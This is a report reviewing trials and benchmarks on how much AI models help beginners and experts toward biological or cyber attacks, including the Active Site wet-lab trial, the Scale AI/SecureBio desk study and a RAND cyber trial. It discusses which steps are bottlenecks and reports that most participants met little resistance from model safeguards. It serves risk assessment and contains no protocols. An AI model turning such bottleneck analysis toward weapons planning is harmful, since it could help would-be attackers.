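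Progress is also uneven across subjects. GPT-6.2 Astra gained on the VCT and on a related test about human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on very rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability.

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. When Anthropic tested its models on analysing pathogens with software, it found that they could sometimes earn very high scores by searching the literature or recalling their training data. Test designers have responded by using material that has never been public. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that asks a model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. That is too few for a precise score, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory. But deciding which experiment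 is worth doing is closer to what an experienced scientist contributes than answering an exam question is.

### Early trials of planning with a model

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have a model with people who don't, and the first studies to do this found little uplift. In 2023 Mouton, Lucas and Guest, also at RAND, had teams play attackers and draft plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts rated the plans, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

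OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Answers were more accurate on average with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each arm had only about 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is better evidence against a large uplift than against a smaller one.

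In their review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models and biological AI tools of the time posed no immediate risk, and they criticised much of the research as speculative or methodologically immature. Their conclusion about risk was a fair reading of the trials they had, but those trials tested models that are now very old. Their criticism of methods remains relevant because several of the same weaknesses appear in later studies that did find an effect.

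### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

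| Group | Average score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 when Deloitte applied its updated rubric to the previous round of tests. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the results as an update on the null result from 2023 and attributes the change to better models. That explanation is probably right, since uplift also rose from model to model within Anthropic's own trials. But the 2023 experiment used different graders, participants and tasks, so comparing the results directly gives little indication of how much models improved.

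The 2.53 is a ratio of marks, not of chances of success. If Amodei had this trial in mind when he wrote of doubled or tripled chances of success, his claim goes beyond what the trial measured. Every plan contained critical failures, including those by participants who had Claude Opus 4. A plan can earn 63% of the marks and still be certain to fail, because work of this kind depends on its weakest step. The number of critical failures is therefore at least as important as the score. Participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group.

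Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, criticise how Anthropic interpreted the ratio. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. It did not explain where these thresholds came from or publish the rubric. Ho and Berg also point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%, which no one can reach if the marks stop at 100%. Keeping the rubric secret may be sensible, since a list of what a good plan contains is itself hazardous, but Anthropic could state the maximum score without harm.

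The result for Claude Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. Ho and Berg think this was largely justified. They think the tests made it plausible that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but did not provide strong evidence for it.

Ho and Berg's wider review of eight AI companies found that most biological tests were either saturated benchmarks or private tests that outsiders could not assess. Four of the companies had apparently published no biological risk tests, and three of those (Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) are known for open-weight models. Ho and Berg add that written tests don't measure manual skills or access to equipment, two of the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. They don't fully accept the sceptics' case, because not all tacit knowledge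 is manual skill and many people already have access to laboratories.

Later models have done better in trials of this kind, though the improvement has been less steady than benchmark scores might suggest. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a virology planning trial. People assisted by that model made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have been a worse adviser than Opus 4.5, and its higher average suggests how much such results vary between small groups. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, the graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

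By September 2026 Anthropic reached a firmer judgement about its newest models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training work towards a known weapon, but does not replace rare expert talent. This admission carries more weight than a reassurance would, because a company can avoid costly safeguards by understating such a risk.

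### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mostly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, used eight sets of questions and tasks instead of one plan. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, who had studied subjects such as English or philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most did one long task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to do it with or without models.

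People in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results. The others could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They could compare the models' answers and keep asking questions for as long as the task allowed, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. This is much closer to the patient, interactive help in the second premise than a benchmark in which a model answers each question once.

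The main result was that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That is an increase by a factor of only about 3.5, because the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy corresponds to odds of about 0.053, and multiplying those by 4.16 gives 0.22, or a chance of 18%. The uplift is large by either measure, but people with models still got more than four-fifths of these difficult questions wrong.

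| Test | Score without models | Score with models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Computational DNA design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

The control group's 5.1% on the VCT is not much better than guessing. In hours of internet access, these people learned almost nothing that helped with troubleshooting questions, and their scores hardly rose as they spent longer on a task. This supports the claim that public information alone is of little use to beginners. Participants who used models kept improving over time on most of the tests.

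Models helped on all of the eight task sets in the table except the last. For that one, the researchers gave every participant the paper that described the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this meant participants had to read one paper rather than search for the right literature. If so, part of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from models finding and choosing information, and less of it from supplying judgement that no document contains. A well-chosen reading list might then provide some of the same help. But the evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests.

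#### Comparison with experts

Four of the task sets had scores from experts working without AI models, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. On the multiple-choice tests, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and a specialist who could spend a day on the problem or ask a colleague might do better.

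#### Models without the novices

On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices using models, so the novices had access to better answers than they submitted. In molecular biology, the model scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biology research, it scored 60.5% and they scored 42.2%.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction helps on more open-ended problems. However, a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which may instead explain the difference. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early because of this.

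The novices seem to have lost marks partly by trusting the models too little. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is therefore right that novices cannot judge a model's advice, but this mattered less than expected on these tests because accepting the advice was usually the better choice. Deferring helps only when the advice is good. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined transcripts from a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site and found that models often gave beginners wrong advice.

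When participants with models said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. Such overconfidence would also waste a lot of material in a laboratory, whereas a mistake in a desk test has no such consequence.

If the user limits the result, uplift can grow without new biological knowledge in the model. People may learn to use models better, or developers may build models that need less from the user. Participants in this study used models from mid-2025, which scored well below late-2026 models on the VCT, so its estimate of uplift is probably too low for current models on the same questions.

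#### Limits of the study

The study had 57 participants, but only ten of them answered the six sets of shorter questions. Those ten gave many answers each, so the estimates are more precise about the questions than about people in general. Some participants had tested language models before, and all of them knew whether they were using one. Most of those who did the written tasks received an hourly wage with no reward for good answers, and a determined person would try harder than they did, with or without a model.

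One of the study's most quoted findings is that 89.6% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. The researchers used a language model to classify what participants had written and counted those who gave no indication of difficulty, which would include anyone who never triggered a refusal. The finding is good evidence that safeguards on the hosted models of mid-2025 seldom interfered with these tasks, but it does not measure how well safeguards stop a request that is plainly about a weapon.

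All of this evidence concerns answers on a screen, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on physical laboratory work as an urgent open question. For premise 2, their study is the strongest evidence so far that models can supply written expertise to people who lack it, including troubleshooting knowledge that an internet search does not easily provide.

### Agents that operate biological software

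Some expert work in biology requires no laboratory. Scientists use specialised software, much of it now based on AI, to predict the shapes of proteins or propose new proteins. Anyone can download many of these programs, but few people outside the field can choose the right one for a problem, get it running, prepare the data and recognise a bad result.

These tools are the clearest example of this report's argument. An agent that can operate them lets non-experts use a file that previously only experts could use, without having to teach them anything. Hand skills matter only when someone wants to make what the software has designed.

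RAND researchers tested whether seven agents built on leading models could select a suitable biological tool for a given task. They then did case studies of how the agents handled two tools, and identified technical barriers to using them successfully. A specialist can choose and start the right program fairly easily, but an outsider would get stuck there first.

SecureBio's tests cover more of the work. One consists of nine protein design tasks, from planning to checking the finished design. When SecureBio gave it to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model showed a strong understanding of the available tools and could combine them with web searches and its own code, but it refused most of the tasks, which left too few results for firm conclusions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a later model that had the best results so far on every task it attempted, although it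 refused the highest-level planning.

Another SecureBio test asks an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions reached 82% of the original tools' reported performance on average. A variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so at least one rebuilt tool outperformed the original. Developers sometimes consider withholding a biological tool they think is dangerous while still publishing a paper about it. If an agent can recreate the tool from the paper, withholding the file achieves much less, because the paper can't be recalled and a capable model can turn it into a working tool. These results may overstate that ability, since the models may have been trained on the tools' original code, and a tool that its developers had never released would be a harder test.

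These abilities have developed quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 was still far from helping to speed up computational work on pathogens, after its models fell clearly below the level of concern on four of six tests. The later summary of Claude Mythos Preview describes a different kind of test, in which models predicted how biological sequences would function. On average, Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of a comparison group drawn from top US specialists in machine learning for biology.

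How much of this a beginner can use depends on how well someone has defined the task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares agents with biologists who had doctorates, laboratory experience and at least two years of coding. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but they had mixed results on work that called for biological creativity and did not automate the whole process. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did far better with models on the computational DNA design task, but the researchers had written the task, stated its goal and decided what would count as success, all of which a beginner working alone would have to do first.

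SecureBio's biologists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on work with both harmless and harmful uses, but they still had to step in because the model had limited judgement and perspective. Beginners usually can't provide that judgement, so for now agents of this kind probably help specialists more than beginners with open-ended projects. The argument about weights is mostly concerned with beginners, but a small number of better-equipped specialists is a serious concern too.

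Desk tests are also starting to simulate laboratory work. Turner describes a test of how much GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself in a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, expects agents to coordinate several biological tools with experimental planning and laboratory automation, and warns that this could make biological capabilities more accessible. However, simulated results are reliable only if the simulation models the laboratory accurately, and a protein design remains a prediction until someone makes and tests the protein.

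## Trials with beginners in working laboratories

A model that answers questions about laboratory work well may still be poor at teaching it. The most direct test is to give beginners a task in a real laboratory, let some of them use a model, and compare how many succeed with and without it. Such trials are rare because they are slow and expensive and need harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. The two most informative are a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and a much larger trial by Active Site, a research non-profit.

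### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had no experience of laboratory biology. All ten could use the internet, and five, chosen at random, could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The task, a common procedure with harmless bacteria, took about three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before.

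On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model had finished. The paper gives the total without it as three, but describes only two successes. With either total, the groups are too small to show whether the model helped. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four.

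The design also made uplift hard to see. When volunteers got stuck, an expert helped them continue, sometimes by helping them write another question for the model. This hid whether the model alone would have helped them when they needed it most. The task was also too easy to show much uplift, because volunteers without the model mostly managed it.

The observers' findings are more useful than the counts. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers could talk to a model by voice and video, the kind of real-time coaching that Bengio and colleagues describe as an advance on written advice. The volunteers found it distracting and generally went back to reading text. That model also often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but some of o1's answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

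Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus less on statistical significance and more on recording where and why people fail. They recommend splitting a task into segments, so that someone who fails an early one can still attempt the rest. They are right that a single pass or fail result leaves out most of what happened. But a detailed record of ten people cannot show whether a model has an effect, or how large it is.

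### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. From late June to late August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, or 156 hours in total.

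An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could switch between the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so in this respect the group was in a similar position to someone running downloaded weights at home. The second group's devices and network blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

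Three of the five tasks formed a core series that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an extension in measuring RNA.

The participants received only safety training and, before random assignment, four hours of training in how to use AI models. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure, work out what the equipment did and pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. They could read online forums but could not post on them or email anyone for advice. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from,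 and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

The trial is a good test of premise 2, that a capable model can supply missing expertise interactively. For eight weeks, the participants had the same kind of help that Amodei worries about and a laboratory to use it in. The trial left out other obstacles. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, the participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents.

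### Why nine successes settle so little

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with models lowering the chance of success, having no effect on it, or doubling it.

The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Suppose models double the chance of success, from 4.5% to 9%. A group of 77 with models would then average about seven successes, and a group of 76 without them between three and four. By chance, the group with models would have four or fewer about one time in six, and the group without them would have five or more about one time in four. Both would happen together about one time in 23, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. If the true chance is 6% in both groups, four and five successes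 are ordinary results. The trial therefore fits no effect better than a doubling, but it cannot exclude either.

The researchers had expected many more successes. They chose the trial's size assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. The specialists and forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected a clear advantage for the model group. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

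The interval runs from about 10 fewer successes per hundred people to about 7 more, so it does exclude a ten-point rise. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier used a rise of that size among people with a science or engineering degree as the threshold for a worrying AI coach. The models of mid-2025 probably did not give that much help to this group, on these tasks, in this amount of time.

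The internet group's results also bear on premise 1, that missing expertise limits harm. Five of the 76 people did all the core tasks in eight weeks with no teacher and no model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from one of the people behind the trial, who notes that experts had previously disagreed a good deal about what beginners could do unaided, so this baseline is useful whatever the effect of the models. The 93% failure rate among people with a stocked laboratory supports the premise. But some people succeeded, and a malicious beginner could keep trying for longer.

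### Single tasks and partial progress

More people succeeded at the separate tasks than at the whole sequence, so these results are more informative about small effects.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
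| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1. Cell culture came closest to a clear result. The people who succeeded with models typically needed three attempts, compared with four for those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded and 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This gives premise 2 some support, because cell culture involves clean working habits and judging by eye whether cells look healthy, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine can take over that sort of judgement. The result should be treated with caution, because the researchers tested four tasks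 separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if models had no effect, the chance that at least one of the four would look as good as cell culture did in the full group could be as high as one in five.

In the internet group, 55% managed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This fits the argument by Jia and colleagues that beginners can pick up basic manual skills within weeks. It also means that experts may misjudge which parts of laboratory work are difficult to learn from public material.

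The table also suggests that the same few people succeeded at everything. Participants could attempt the virus task only after making progress in cell culture. If success at the virus task had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about two people in each group would have done both. Instead, four people in one group and five in the other did both, and they also succeeded at cell culture. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with or without models. The headline comparison therefore partly reflects how many unusually able people were assigned to each group by chance, and with totals of four and five, one person more or fewer makes a visible difference.

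#### The pooled estimate

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability, and assumed that AI help has a similar, though not identical, effect on each task. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive.

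This is probably the best single number from the trial, because it uses several hundred results instead of nine successes. It is still a reasonable guess, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and it assumes that a result in one task is informative about the others. The same approach gives 1.32 for the full core sequence, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site quotes that range in its summary as its best estimate for the average novice, which makes the main result look more precise than the raw count of successes does.

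An uplift of 1.42 per task would matter more over a long project than a short one. If it applied independently to each of three necessary tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42 cubed, or nearly 2.9. There was no sign of this in the trial, and the modelled figure for the whole sequence is much lower.

#### Steps along the way

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, from starting the task to completing it. The share of people who reached each step was higher in the model group, except for the last step of assembling DNA. The estimated probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

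The result of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so an early lead shows up again at each later step. Several of the early steps are also small achievements, such as beginning the task or asking for materials, whether or not they were the right ones. The finding does suggest that a model helps beginners get started, which matters because many failed before doing any meaningful work. It is uncertain whether a head start leads to more completed projects. With another two months, the model group might have finished more often, or the internet group might have caught up.

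### How participants used the models

The model group used the models heavily, averaging 23 prompts a day. Yet at the end, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Laboratory skills are partly visual, and a video can show how to hold and move things in a way that text cannot. Instructional videos also cannot be recalled once released, and both groups had them. Some of the practical skill missing from written instructions is therefore already public, which reduces what a model can add.

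Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that models helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the people with models seem to have lost confidence because of the models themselves, not just because the work was difficult.

About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture. But the estimate for heavy use is too uncertain to rule out a real benefit, and it may understate any benefit because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help.

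### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

Assembling DNA was the one task on which the model group did slightly worse. People can start it at a computer, by choosing which of the available materials to use and which method suits those materials. Hong and colleagues had noticed that models were often not good at this part, though they should be. People with models asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate.

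In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of this task, comparing what participants had requested with what they wrote in their notebooks. Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, the trial originally counted 56 as having requested the correct ones, so almost all the later failures seemed to be failures in the lab work. But many of those 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis instead counted what each person used in their last attempt.

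| Stage reached | Participants with models | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to use models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the correct materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. The original count would have put 44 people in the last group, so bad planning was a much larger cause of failure than the trial had suggested.

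#### Twelve of 77 or twelve of 29

Of the 77 beginners randomly assigned to use mid-2025 models, 12 (16%) succeeded. This is the right figure for what beginners achieved with those models, because it includes everyone assigned to that group. The same 12 were 41% of the 29 people who reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan, but that figure covers only that stage. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%.

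The figure may be too high because the 29 people had already passed a test of care and understanding that 31 others had failed, and careful people are probably better at bench work too. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 60 people who requested materials were careful, and that 24 of them and five of the others ended up with a workable plan. If the careful people had a 48% chance of success at the bench and the others 10%, about 12 of the 29 would succeed, as in the trial. But if all 60 had received a workable plan, only about 17 would have succeeded, or 29%.

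Counting only the last attempt may push the figure up further, because someone who began with a good plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a bad plan counts as a planning failure. The figure may also be biased downward, since people who found a good plan late had little time left to carry it out.

#### What better advice might have changed

These counts are for the group with models, so they explain why that group did poorly but not why it did no better than the internet group, in which 14 of 76 people succeeded. Comparing the groups stage by stage would require going through the internet group's notebooks in the same way, because people without models may also have requested the correct materials and then used the wrong ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the models' guidance was worse than a search engine's or about equally bad.

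If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished, about 1.75 times the internet group's rate. If 29% had succeeded instead, as in the invented example, the ratio would be about 1.2. This rough calculation suggests that perfect advice about this one choice could have turned a small disadvantage into an advantage, but probably not a very large one.

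Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could show more uplift. SecureBio already held that inexperience is a weak protection, and Nelly Mak, a co-author of the reanalysis, also helped write the article that argues this. However, the counts come from notebooks, and a prior opinion is unlikely to have changed them much. The evidence about newer models is less direct, because it concerns the quality of their answers and not what a beginner did with them.

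### What held the beginners back

People have interpreted the trial differently. If hands-on skill was the barrier, the sceptics are right that a text-based adviser cannot do much about it, and smarter models will not help without robots or much better ways of demonstrating a movement. The preference for YouTube supports this reading, as do the 17 people who had a workable plan and still failed. The cell culture results count against it, and so does the reanalysis, at least for DNA assembly, where more people failed in planning than at the bench.

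The models' wrong advice is the better explanation for that task. It is also the least reassuring, because developers have been correcting such errors quickly. If bad advice was the main reason for the null result, the result applies to the models of summer 2025 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026. But bad advice does not explain why few people in either group managed to produce the virus or measure RNA, and nobody has published an equally close analysis of those tasks.

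Hong and colleagues also suggest that the models could have provided enough information but the beginners may have failed to get it, because a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise an incomplete answer. The desk study by Zhang and colleagues supports this, since the best models working alone often beat the beginners who were using them. One of several hypotheses METR offers is that the trial might underestimate what the models could do in practice if participants were slow to learn how to use AI well. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate real-world effects.

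Poor questions and bad advice are hard to separate, because a vague question is more likely to get a wrong answer. The distinction may matter less as models improve, since a model that gives a good answer to a poor question removes part of both problems. The reanalysis found this improvement between 2025 and 2026. Better answers would not improve beginners' manual skill, however, so a repeat of the trial with current models would probably find more uplift in planning and troubleshooting, with manual skill making up a larger share of the remaining difficulty. How much that would raise the number of people who finish can only be guessed until someone runs the trial again.

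### Newer tests without people

The newest laboratory tests have examined models alone, without a beginner carrying out their advice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI notes that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. This makes the test closer to troubleshooting than a textbook question is, although the agent still receives data that somebody else has collected properly.

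Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) looked at a later stage of the work in *LabBench*, a different test from the LAB-Bench that Zhang and colleagues used. They took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave agents the information available at the time and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The 41% may understate their ability, because the marking compares an agent's choice with what the laboratory decided, and another choice might sometimes have been just as good.

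In late-2026 models tested without beginners, a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that an agent had the knowledge it needed. The same problem of drawing out what a model knows arose in the beginners' trial. This suggests that experienced scientists would gain most from such a model, because they can often supply the hint that a beginner usually cannot.

### The case for measuring expert uplift

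There is a good argument that these trials test the wrong people first. Someone with laboratory training can ask precise questions, notice wrong advice and carry out good advice. They may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, which a model can supply long before it can guide a beginner through the whole process. If so, testing for expert uplift would give earlier warning, and a policy that waits for beginners to succeed would react only after models had been helping specialists for some time. Past groups such as Aum Shinrikyo also had trained members.

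The main reply is that there are far more beginners. Righetti's estimates imply that about 200,000 people with a relevant bachelor's degree could do the laboratory work unaided, compared with about 30,000 with a relevant doctorate. Any improvement for the larger group reaches more people who might have bad intentions. This is a strong reason to keep measuring novice uplift, but it doesn't weaken the argument about timing. Comparing the sizes of the two groups also leaves out the more harmful projects that specialists could attempt.

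Researchers have hardly measured expert uplift in laboratories. Most of the evidence comes from desk-based studies, such as Anthropic's planning trials, or from experts' impressions of a model, such as those of SecureBio's biologists. Hong and colleagues mention demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers. These are consistent with experts gaining more than beginners, but they were not comparable trials.

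METR recommends that researchers start piloting designs for expert uplift trials now, because these trials will be harder to run than the one with beginners. Experts are difficult to recruit. Original research often lacks the clear standard of success that an established procedure has, and studying it in a field with military uses requires closer oversight. Experts also differ from each other much more than beginners do. In a *crossover* design, each expert would do one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order. This could help because researchers would compare each expert's results with their own. However, an expert who uses the model first may apply its advice in the second task, which would make the model look less useful than it was. Assigning each expert at random to work either with or without the model would avoid this, but it would require a larger group, which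 would be hard to recruit.

### Why a trial cannot keep up with releases

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. According to METR, four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies usually plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, so a trial this long cannot be a condition of every release. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year instead and using them to check whether the faster tests are reliable.

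METR states that the reasoning behind that proposal does not hold for releases that cannot be rolled back, which include open-weight models. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, and a few months at a higher level of risk may be tolerable. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. If they had found a large uplift instead of a small and uncertain one, the companies whose hosted models they tested could still have acted on it, but a developer that had released the weights of an equally capable model in the summer of 2025 could not have withdrawn them.

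## Trials and agent tests in computer attack

Computer attackers also rely on files that nobody can take back, such as leaked attack tools and published descriptions of software flaws. Using them takes some skill. Attackers who lack it, often called *script kiddies*, run programs written by more skilled people. *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that AI-generated attacks often exploit known flaws, which takes less precision than exploiting unknown ones.

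Cyberattacks are a useful comparison with biology because they involve no physical step. An attack consists of code and commands, which an agent can write and run without human help. Researchers can also test the real skill safely on practice systems, whereas a biology trial has to use a harmless stand-in.

The comparison is imperfect because companies can fix software flaws, and tools that exploit a flaw stop working on every machine that installs the fix. Genomes don't become obsolete in this way. Even so, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that one new flaw in widely used software can expose millions of systems almost at once, as the Log4j flaw did in 2021.

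### The RAND trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to measure how much models help less-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They used the models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

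The researchers divided participants into novices and technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end. AI made no statistically significant difference to overall completion in either group. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, but the trial was too small to measure these differences precisely. For example, if each tier had 39 people with AI and 39 without, and 30% of the novices without AI finished, the 95% confidence interval for an 18-point rise would run from about −3 to 39 points. The 13-point gap between the tiers would be even less certain, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way, so the trial is only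 weak evidence that novices gain more.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish, the true speedup was probably larger than these figures.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Similarly, the Active Site laboratory trial found clearer evidence that models helped beginners start tasks than that they helped them finish. Similar results in such different fields make it more believable that chatbots of 2025 were good at getting people started.

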